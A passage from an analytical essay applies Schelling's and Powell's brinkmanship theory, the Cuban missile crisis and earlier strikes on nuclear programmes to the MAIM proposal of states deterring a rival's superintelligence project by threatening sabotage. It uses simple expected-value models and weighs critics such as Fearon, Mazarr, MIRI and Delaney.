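No government has such a box, but the example shows that the mechanism requires a danger both sides dread. If the disaster would hurt only the target, the threatener could simply threaten to cause it on purpose. The target, in turn, would have no reason to give way to avoid a disaster that would hurt only the threatener.

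Both sides also have to perceive the risk, and words alone are unlikely to convince them. A government can't announce that yesterday it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war and today it is 7 per cent ready. It has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can control the situation. A threat to tip over a rowing boat sounds silly until the person making it starts rocking the boat. Pauly and McDermott (2023) note in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that Schelling's purest real-life example was a fighter jet "buzzing" another aircraft, or flying dangerously close to it.

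Finally, the target must be able to end the danger quickly enough by complying. If the risk would stay the same whatever the target did, the target would have no reason to comply. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky and because the Communist side could raise or lower the risk by how it responded, but he did not present evidence for this.

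The risk must also be small enough to give the target time to comply. An ordinary deterrent threat is supposed to be carried out only if the target disobeys, so an excessive one may be harmless. The roulette box is dangerous as soon as the threatener switches it on. If it were certain to explode on the first day, it would kill everyone before the enemy could give way. A 1 per cent chance of explosion each week gives the enemy time and still becomes frightening if the enemy delays. Even ordinary threats can misfire, as when a guard dog bites someone who was not trespassing. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) cite the danger of such errors as the reason to keep a threat as small as possible.

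In a real crisis, unlike with the box, the threatener can usually stop. It can recall its ships or stand down its forces, so the target may hold out in the hope that the threatener will lose its nerve first. Schelling accepted this but thought the threatener had still gained something, because the target would have won by default if neither side had acted and now has to win a contest of nerves.

### How much risk each side will run

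Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned this contest into a mathematical model. He defined a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster that it would run in order to prevail. Let *w* be what the state gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by giving way, and *d* what it loses in the disaster. If it runs a risk *r* and is then sure to prevail unless the disaster happens, its average result is *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. Giving way yields −*s*. Running the risk is worthwhile as long as

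*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*

and the largest *r* that satisfies this is

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

A state will run more risk if it has more to gain by winning or more to lose by giving way, and less if the disaster would be worse.

The formula applies to both the racing state and the threatening state. Suppose the disaster is a war in which each would lose 100, and leave aside the option of sabotage at a loss of 9. The racing state gains 10 by winning and loses nothing by stopping. The threatening state gains nothing by winning, since it only wants to keep things as they are, but it loses something if its rival races on. The table shows two versions of the threatening state, one with much more to fear from the rival's project.

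| State | Gain from prevailing | Loss from giving way | Loss in the disaster | Largest risk it would run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing state | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10/110, about 9% |
| Threatening state, less afraid | 0 | 6 | 100 | 6/100, or 6% |
| Threatening state, more afraid | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20/100, or 20% |

The racing state, which is less frightened, gives way because its rival will tolerate more risk. The rival prevails even though it would never start the war on purpose, since losing 100 is five times as bad as losing 20.

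If the danger of war were 1 per cent a week, and each side had fixed its limit at the start, the less frightened state would give way in the seventh week, when the total risk passed 6 per cent. The racing state could hold out until the tenth. But if both sides knew these numbers, there would be no crisis, because a state that knows it will eventually give way does better to do so immediately, before running any risk. The same is true if each side knows only which of them is more resolute.

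In Powell's model, then, crises happen only when the balance of resolve is unclear. He compares a crisis to an auction in which the bidders bid risk instead of money. The side willing to run the greater risk wins, but both sides run the risk that has built up by the time the loser drops out. As a crisis goes on, each side learns that the other is more determined than it had thought, until one decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies the danger.

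States in this model are cautious. In one of Powell's illustrations, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's limit is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own limit is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It would accept a 10 per cent risk for certain victory, but holding on a little longer adds danger and makes victory only more likely, not certain. Powell uses this to answer critics who take leaders' reluctance to run risks as evidence against the theory. The political scientist Richard Betts, for example, called Schelling's approach "risk-maximizing".

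Each side's beliefs about the other's resolve also matter. A state with a reputation for resolve can push harder because its rival expects to lose and backs down sooner. The danger is greatest when the two seem equally determined and falls when either is clearly more determined. A threatening state whose fears are real but hidden could therefore end up in a crisis that it would have avoided if its rival had understood how frightened it was.

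The model lets each side choose only when to quit, not how fast the danger grows, and the balance of military power hardly matters in it. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, revised the model so that a state that uses more force becomes stronger on the ground but also raises the risk of losing control. In this version, the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side, the less force the challenger uses. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* also treats conventional forces as affecting both the local balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. It models a dispute over something that matters to both states, though neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it.

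*Threading the Needle* (2025) moves further from Schelling. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional success, if it has a military option that would work without escalating to the level it wants to avoid. Such a state tries to keep the risk of escalation low while it applies pressure, whereas Schelling's threatener uses that risk to apply the pressure.

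### The Cuban missile crisis

The standard example of Schelling's theory is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when American reconnaissance discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles already there, but it brought American and Soviet ships close together, and either side might have opened fire. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, eventually agreed to withdraw the missiles.

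Meanwhile, several things happened that neither leader had planned. An American U-2 spy plane got lost and entered Soviet airspace. Pauly and McDermott report that the fighters sent to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American warning radars, which crews had hurriedly turned to face south, were prone to false alarms, and there were several false warnings of missiles.

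These incidents show that Schelling's risk was real, but not that Kennedy used it as a threat or that Khrushchev gave way because of it. The American records give better evidence about Kennedy. Powell cites Trachtenberg, who concluded from them that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence what the Soviet Union could do. Trachtenberg's support is significant because he was sceptical about audience costs and thought, wrongly in Powell's view, that the theory required leaders to be eager for risk.

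Khrushchev's motives are harder to determine. The United States had a much larger nuclear arsenal and far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, so he also had reason to fear a deliberate attack. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could have accepted that bargain because he feared an accident, because he feared an invasion, or because he valued the concessions themselves. The concessions do fit the requirement that complying must bring relief, since he could expect the danger to end if he withdrew the Soviet missiles.

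Dixit and colleagues built a numerical model of the crisis, and their results suggest that it came very close to war. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that the danger produced the settlement. The two leaders could have settled for other reasons.

### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have also looked for the effect across many crises, and two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* seem to disagree. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined more than 200 military threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force others to change their behaviour, and found that threats from nuclear-armed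 states were no more likely to succeed than other threats.

Kroenig's explanation is a version of brinkmanship. A state with a superior arsenal might destroy some of its enemy's weapons before the enemy could use them, so it would suffer less in a war (a smaller *d* in the formula) and can run more risk. If the less frightened threatening state could cut its losses in a war from 100 to 50, its limit would rise from 6 to 12 per cent, and it would outlast the racing state, whose limit is 9 per cent. Pauly and McDermott compare this to a climber who tries to cut the rope joining him to another climber before pushing the other off the cliff, when both may still fall if the rope does not break.

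Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing a rival to change course. A state can't use them to seize what it wants, and using them would harm the state too much for the threat to be believable.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Kroenig asks which side wins when both have nuclear weapons, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's threats work better in general. A larger arsenal could help against another nuclear power even if nuclear weapons helped little in most disputes. Kroenig's 52 pairings are also not independent tests, since a single crisis can supply more than one pairing.

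Neither study measures how close each crisis came to getting out of control, which is what Schelling's theory is about. Powell's model also predicts that states will avoid crises whose outcome they can foresee. If a larger arsenal gives one side an obvious advantage, the other may give way before there is a crisis to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions about crises that never happened. On the whole, the statistics are better evidence on whether nuclear weapons help states get their way than on whether uncontrolled risk does.

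Sechser and Fuhrmann have since criticized the mechanism more directly, calling it "the brinkmanship myth". They argue that leaders in a crisis try to stay in control, so threats that leave something to chance are rare. Pauly and McDermott reply that this focus on leaders' efforts is misplaced, because chance events can surround leaders however hard they try to control the consequences.

### Whether accidents or leaders create the danger

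Pauly and McDermott argue, against Schelling, that an accident cannot turn into a nuclear war by itself unless one side has built a machine that retaliates automatically. Even if a nuclear weapon exploded by mistake, somebody would still have to order the response. Kennedy, for example, did not retaliate when the U-2 was shot down over Cuba. If leaders always chose sensibly, they would stop after each accident, and accidents would give nobody much leverage. Powell made a related argument in 1985, writing that the threat relies on someone acting irrationally.

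They solve this by placing the uncertainty in the people who decide. A leader who still has a choice may choose badly out of anger, humiliation or panic, or after misreading a warning. Subordinates may act without permission, as commanders have often done in conventional wars. In a limited war, a leader may unknowingly cross a line that matters to the enemy, who then decides whether to escalate. In each case there is a real chance of disaster even though someone has to choose it.

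Emotions could make leaders either more or less likely to carry out a threat. The studies that Pauly and McDermott review suggest that angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people are more cautious. Leaders sometimes use this in bargaining. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow were so angry that they wanted to send troops. The remark would have made little sense as a threat if Kissinger had believed that Soviet leaders only weighed costs and benefits.

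A defender of Schelling could answer that he already allowed for much of this. His list of causes includes panic, madness, misunderstanding and the misuse of authority, and he wrote that decisions in a crisis are "not altogether deliberate". Pauly and McDermott acknowledge that he mentioned these things, and organise their own account around them. They are right, however, that formal models like Powell's include little about how an accident becomes a war. In Powell's 2003 model, the risk rises with time and nobody decides to launch anything.

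Their account makes it harder to separate chance from undisclosed choice. If leaders can't predict how they would react to an attack, they are a source of chance in Schelling's sense, even though the reaction would be their own. But they are hiding a choice if they know they would stay calm and only pretend otherwise.

President Nixon tried the second approach in 1969. He wanted North Vietnam and the Soviet Union to think he was too angry about communism for anyone to restrain, and he sent eighteen B-52 bombers armed with nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. A North Vietnamese official, Nguyen Co Thach, later said his government had seen through the act. It also saw that American troops were leaving Vietnam, which weakened Nixon's threat.

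Nixon might have failed even if Hanoi had believed he was out of control. A leader who is truly out of control may attack whether or not the other side complies, so complying may not make it any safer. Pauly and McDermott conclude that the target must trust the threatener to some extent. It has to believe that the threatener might lose control if the crisis continues, and that the threatener can end the danger once its demands are met.

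Pauly and McDermott cite evidence that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see their opponents as more united and disciplined than they are. Leaders who make these mistakes will underrate the risk of an accident, so they will feel less pressure to give way than Schelling's theory assumes. They may then stay in the crisis longer, even though the danger is no smaller.

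## Would a government carry out the sabotage if nothing bound it to?

Schelling devised his two solutions for threats that the threatener would rather not carry out. The sabotage example is such a case only because it uses invented numbers under which attacking is worse for the threatening state than standing aside. A government that was frightened enough would attack even if nothing bound it to.

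Sabotage may still prevent the harm, so a government has a reason to carry it out even if nothing binds it to. A leader has little reason to go through with nuclear retaliation, which comes too late to save anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja build much of their defence of MAIM on this difference. The threatening state also doesn't need to identify a culprit, since it already knows whose data centres it is targeting.

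Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge by Rehman and his RAND colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think those words better describe the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. They also expect little reluctance inside the agencies concerned, because intelligence services and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology as part of their job, even when the stakes are low.

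Deterrence theory allows for threats that a government would carry out even if nothing bound it to. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller points out that leaders are not always tempted to abandon a threat once it has failed to deter, because carrying it out is sometimes "a simple act of self-interest". Mueller was discussing retaliation by a state whose AI projects had come under attack, but we can also ask whether sabotage would serve the interests of the state that threatened it.

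### When sabotage is worth its cost

Suppose a government is deciding whether to attack a rival's project. Let *q* be the chance that the project, left alone, would bring dominance or disaster, and let *L* be what the threatening state would then lose. Sabotage stops the project with probability *s*. It also has an expected cost, *C*, which covers retaliation and the risk of war, and which the government bears whether or not the sabotage works. (In earlier examples *q* and *s* stood for other things.)

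If the government stands aside, it loses *qL* on average. If it attacks, the project survives with probability 1 − *s*, so it loses *q*(1 − *s*)*L* + *C*. Attacking is the smaller loss when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the average loss that sabotage prevents. The table sets *L* at 100 and *C* at 12, and follows an imaginary project from its early stages to the brink of superintelligence.

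| Stage of the project | Chance of dominance or disaster (*q*) | Chance that sabotage stops it (*s*) | Average loss averted | Cost of escalation | Does an unbound government attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 12 | No |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 12 | No |

In the early stage the project is easy to wreck but will probably come to nothing anyway, so even sabotage that was certain to work would avert a loss of only 10. In the late stage the government is nearly sure of the danger but can do almost nothing to stop it, because the racing state has hardened its project, copied its models elsewhere, or used its AI for defence. The middle stage is the only one in which the danger is clear enough and the project still exposed enough to justify an attack.

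An unbound government also has a reason to wait. Suppose the early figure of 0.1 means that the project has one chance in four of reaching the middle stage, where the danger is 0.4, and otherwise fails. A government that waits, and attacks only if the project gets that far, gains 8 a quarter of the time, or 2 on average. Attacking at once leaves it 4 worse off on average. But if the government doesn't notice the middle stage before the late one arrives, it never attacks. A racing state that understood this would try to get through the middle stage quickly or in secret.

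Researchers at RAND have used similar variables to study preventive attacks. The newsletter Import AI quotes their list: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the available strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the condition. The fourth affects *L*, since a state that expects to fight a rival some day has more to fear from that rival's superintelligence.

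Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the framework to three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They find preventive war more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The condition suggests that this is because a state that already has the more powerful AI can expect its sabotage to work better and its rival's retaliation to hurt less. MAIM mostly relies on attacks by the state that is behind, which can expect less success and more harmful retaliation.

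### How much would the loser of the race lose?

James Fearon doubts that *L* is anywhere near total. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser of an AI race from conquest by a state with superintelligence. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by China or America, although it has a minuscule economy and only 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's.

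The winner could remove that protection only with a first strike that disarmed the loser or a nearly perfect defence against the loser's weapons. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, however clever the AI. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test. A missile shield would have to cope with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, and even a perfect one would not stop an enemy from smuggling in small nuclear devices, as traffickers do with drugs. He concludes that decisive "wonder weapons" are not likely enough to warrant preemptive attacks.

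In the middle stage of the example, an attack makes sense only if *L* is above 60. If Fearon persuaded a government that it stood to lose 50 rather than 100, sabotage would prevent an average loss of 10 but cause a loss of 12, so the government would not attack.

Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of a sudden disarming strike, because the success of such a strike would depend on things that nobody can test or know in advance, and that greater intelligence would not necessarily reveal. It is weaker as an estimate of everything a state could lose. A state can keep its territory and still lose its markets, its influence and any hope of catching up, and Fearon accepts that AI could bring one side massive economic growth. He also says that he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents, so his argument does not address the loss-of-control half of MAIM's dilemma.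 A nuclear deterrent offers little protection against a rival's AI that nobody controls.

If both states have nuclear weapons, the threatening state has less to fear from losing the race and more to fear from attacking the leader. Both effects make it less likely to carry out the sabotage if nothing binds it to.

Other writers doubt that the leader would pull far enough ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025 and note that it could probably stay close by stealing American models. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one state impose its will on the rest. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) adds that a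 state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail.

But MAIM's proponents expect an intelligence recursion to make even a small lead decisive. If they are right, a government might pass from the early stage to the late one in a few months, and believe for most of that time that progress was gradual.

A government acts on its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. Mueller makes this point in Kreps and colleagues, and it applies to Fearon's argument as much as to MAIM's. A leader who wrongly expects the rival's AI to cancel the nuclear deterrent may attack, while one who wrongly dismisses that possibility will not attack. Mazarr reported in early 2026 that most accounts of Chinese official thinking found no sense that a moment of profound disadvantage was approaching.

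China's leaders might even prefer that the Americans succeed. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which they let the Americans win the race, steal the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then destroy what they hoped to copy. One defender of MAIM, commenting on the article by Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that theft should count as a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft probably would narrow the gap, but a racing state that expects it has a reason to improve its security, and much less reason to stop.

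### Can sabotage stop a project, or only slow it?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions it lists for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly, and both its capability and its will to carry out the threat must be credible. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must weigh harm against gain when it decides how to act.

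The first three conditions concern red lines, which raise separate problems. The condition for unbound action is that a government is willing to carry out the sabotage without being bound to. That willingness depends partly on capability, since few governments would risk a war for an attack they expected to fail.

MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay a superintelligence project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would have a good chance of noticing interference and could go back to a version saved before the damage. A cyberweapon that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine at sites run by different organisations, and operators could interrupt it by turning off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could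 have. Missiles and drones would also struggle to hit enough of the hardware.

MIRI's essay adds an observation from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act as governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued. Its author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even physical strikes halted AI development, but called this a limited sample. The games are also weak evidence about whether sabotage works, because the people who design and run them largely decide what an attack achieves. They are a little more informative about willingness to attack, since the players did so without being bound to.

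Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI projects as much more fragile. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot for a state to put underground easily. They consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. None of this contradicts MIRI's claim, because a project that is easy to damage can still recover.

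But delay alone may be enough to justify an attack. The condition also holds if *s* is the share of the danger that sabotage removes, instead of the chance that it ends the project. In the middle stage, the danger without an attack is 40 (a 0.4 chance of losing 100), so an attack that brings a loss of 12 is worthwhile if it removes more than 30 per cent of that danger. If the threatening state is six months behind, a six-month delay could let it draw level. It might also use the time to negotiate. But if the racing state rebuilds, the threatening state may have to attack again and lose another 12, and the two attacks together would have to remove more than 60 per cent of the danger to be worthwhile.

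This makes more convincing Hendrycks and Khoja's point that even a state determined to race would have to divert money from research to protection. The point was not very convincing as an account of deterrence, but it is quite a good reason for the threatening state to go through with an attack. The attacker gains from both the added cost and the delay, and a government's threat is easier to believe when it expects to gain from carrying it out.

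The racing state can also lower *s* on purpose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient whatever course the technology takes. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating parts of it. Lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.25 in the middle stage would reduce the loss averted from 20 to 10, so a government with nothing binding it would no longer have a reason to attack at any stage. But it would be difficult to protect the industry that well. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker can choose among many weak points, so a defence that leaves some of them open may achieve little.

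### What would an attack cost the attacker?

Mazarr, who wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM with Rehman and Mueller, now summarises its verdict by saying that the basic threat "just isn't credible". His later essay gives three reasons, which involve several terms of the condition. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so an attack would either fail (a low *s*) or be catastrophic (a high *C*). Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, which keeps *q* low or uncertain. And a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, as in the late stage of the example.

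Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets is persuasive if the aim is to cripple a whole country's AI industry. But a threatening state might need to hit far fewer to set back the one project it feared most, especially if that project depended on a few very large sites. Mazarr's point about intelligence is stronger. The case for attacking in the middle stage depends on telling a 0.4 chance of disaster from a 0.1 chance, and a government that cannot tell them apart cannot know when to attack.

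Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the racing state could deter the sabotage. The American government declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before launching a cyberattack on American data centres, let alone a missile strike, and might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States could strengthen the deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation.

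Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such warnings work. They cite American hints of a nuclear response to cyberattacks as a successful deterrent, and observe that nobody has brought down the American power grid. But if the prospect of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, it may protect data centres too, which counts against their view that a rival would go ahead with the sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an obvious red line, a visible attack, an attacker the victim can identify, and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt that it has the other three: retaliatory forces that survive a first strike, near-certainty that retaliation will succeed, and little danger of losing control of the weapons.

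Hendrycks and Khoja's objection to nuclear standards removes some items from this list. A state that attacks first does not need forces that can survive an attack, and it benefits if its victim cannot tell who was responsible, because that makes retaliation less likely and so lowers *C*. But preemption needs visibility and reliable success, which determine *q* and *s*, at least as much as retaliation does.

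The cost of an attack also depends on its type. Mueller is confident that sabotage below some threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, though nobody can say in advance exactly where that threshold lies. Attacks small enough to hide tend to do less damage, so *s* and *C* usually rise together as attacks escalate. Suppose a covert cyberattack on the early-stage project removed only 20 per cent of the danger but had an expected cost of 1. It would avert an average loss of 2, so the government would go ahead. Missile strikes on the same project, with an *s* of 0.8 and a *C* of 12, would avert an average loss of only 8, so the government would not launch them.

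Missile strikes may be especially risky for China. In a footnote to his review, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney reports that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike on the United States that the Americans would know to be non-nuclear. An attempt to destroy a few data centres with conventional warheads might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

A government would have diplomatic reasons, among others, to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once security officials understand what superintelligence would mean, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may shift, but a government that has to act before they do will face the diplomatic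 damage that such an attack would do today.

The subject now seems at least open to discussion. In August 2026, a CNAS report advised American policymakers to run a scenario exercise on when and how they might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the report as suggesting such strikes and said that critics widely considered this reckless. An exercise is a much milder proposal than an attack, and the recommendation to hold one implies that American officials do not yet know when they would intervene.

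### Putting a number on it

Delaney estimates the probability that the whole mechanism would work, in the case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He divides the argument into three premises. First, China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States develops superintelligence alone (70 per cent likely). Second, if China expects this, it takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent). Third, if both of those hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

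Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but they do not need to be independent for him to multiply their probabilities. He states the second and third premises as conditional on the earlier ones, and conditional probabilities multiply correctly however closely the events are related. There is some reason to doubt, though, that he chose the conditional figures with the relationships in mind. He notes himself that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. So if China does attack, the United States probably looked likely to back down.

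The answer could change noticeably if China can partly tell whether the United States would yield. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would yield, and China attacks 80 per cent of the time if it would and 30 per cent of the time if it would not. China then attacks 60 per cent of the time overall, the same as Delaney's figure. But the United States would yield in 80 per cent of the cases where China attacks, so the answer rises from 25 to about 34 per cent.

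One reader who commented on the essay thought the premises were very highly correlated in practice and gave each a higher probability, at 90, 95 and 70 per cent, or about 60 per cent together. The 95 per cent applied only to milder sabotage. The reader put China's willingness to carry out direct strikes, especially nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, at perhaps 20 per cent. Another reader thought 70 per cent was much too high for the first premise, because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology firms could always assure them that they were only slightly behind.

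Only the first two premises bear on whether an unbound government would attack, and together they give a probability of 42 per cent. That figure covers ability as well as will, because Delaney counts the second premise as true only if the attacks cause a six-month delay. It also leaves out any sabotage by a Chinese government that did not fear disempowerment but wanted to keep up. All these figures are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing where people disagree, but 42 per cent is high enough that a threat to attack would be far from a bluff.

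A 42 per cent chance of sabotage may also be too low to deter. In the original sabotage example, the racing state gained 10 if nobody interfered and lost 5 if sabotage succeeded, so it would still gain 3.7 on average by racing. It would prefer to stop only if the chance of sabotage exceeded two thirds.

### A threat that is too easy to believe

If sabotage has small enough downsides for the threatening state, that state has the opposite problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by choosing the hostile option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither chose it. In this game, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium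 is mutual sabotage.

Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting each punish the other later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or misalignment.

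In the one-shot game, nobody would doubt a threat of sabotage. But the threat would not deter, because a state that will be sabotaged whether it races or holds back has no reason to hold back. For deterrence, sabotage has to be worthwhile if the rival races but not if it stops. The condition allows for this, because *q* falls towards zero if the rival gives up the dangerous project, and then even an attack with little downside is no longer worthwhile. However, a government that wants to weaken its rival for other reasons would sabotage it anyway.

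MIRI's author saw low-level sabotage of this kind in the tabletop exercises. The more confident of Delaney's readers also predicts it, expecting several years of persistent cyberattacks while both countries make fairly smooth progress. If that is right, governments need no commitment to carry out the lower steps on the escalation ladder, but those steps would not stop either country's project.

### Where a commitment would change the outcome

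A government that has bound itself to its threat will attack whenever the loss averted plus the penalty for backing down exceeds the cost of attacking. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 4 in the early stage and 3 in the late stage, but can be zero in the middle stage.

That settles whether the government would attack, but not whether expecting an attack would make the racing state stop racing. The table uses the same gain of 10 and loss of 5 for the racing state, and shows its average result from racing if it is certain an attack will come.

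| Stage of the project | Penalty needed to make the attack believable | Racing state's average result if it expects an attack | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | More than 4 | −2 | Yes |
| Middle | None | +2.5 | No |
| Late | More than 3 | +8.5 | No |

In the middle stage, a commitment is unnecessary because the government would attack anyway. Its rival, knowing this, would race and accept the risk. In the late stage, a commitment would make the threat believable but no more effective, because the attack would nearly always fail. To deter its rival at either stage, the government would need more reliable sabotage or a threat to hurt the rival in some other way. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion and warns that moving from denial to punishment would bring a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

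A commitment matters most in the early stage, when sabotage would work well enough to deter a rival but a government free to choose would not find it worthwhile. MIRI would like states to draw their red lines at about this stage, for example at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. These activities are easier to monitor than an intelligence recursion, but they are also further from any disaster, so a government with no commitment would find it harder to justify a war over them.

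If the rival raced despite such an early commitment, the government would have to attack a project that had a 90 per cent chance of failing anyway. It would lose 14 on average, 12 from escalation and 2 from the chance that the sabotage failed and the project succeeded. A government that made no commitment and attacked only in the middle stage would lose 8 on average. If its threat deterred nobody without a commitment, committing would be better only if it reduced the chance of racing to below about 57 per cent.

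A commitment could also help when the threatening state would attack anyway but the racing state does not realise it. The racing state might estimate *L* at 50 when the threatening state's leaders privately put it at 100, and so dismiss a threat that those leaders intend to carry out. Because the problem is a lack of information, the leaders might correct the mistake with a sunk-cost signal or a frank account of their fears, without obliging themselves to attack if their own estimate later changed.

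## What happened when states threatened to stop a rival's nuclear programme?

No state is known to have attacked a rival's superintelligence project, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States has since gone to war with Iran again.

States attacked nuclear facilities 16 times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars. Wartime raids are weak evidence about deterrence, because a government already at war risks much less by bombing one more target. They do show how hard it can be to permanently disable a nuclear facility. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) describes repeated Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production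 back by a few months. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel.

### Iraq and the Begin doctrine

Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad that France supplied to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had the right to inspect it. Israeli leaders feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. In 1977 they asked Iran to join an attack on Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran declined. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes how Israel's government then tried diplomatic pressure while its planners prepared a raid. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets bombed the reactor but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

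Israel had not publicly committed to the raid, and its government would have faced no penalty for calling it off. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that an Iraqi bomb would have meant "another Holocaust". A government that expects so large a loss, and can avert it by destroying one building, easily meets the condition for attacking without a commitment. Iraq knew it had enemies willing to bomb the reactor, because one had already tried, but it kept building.

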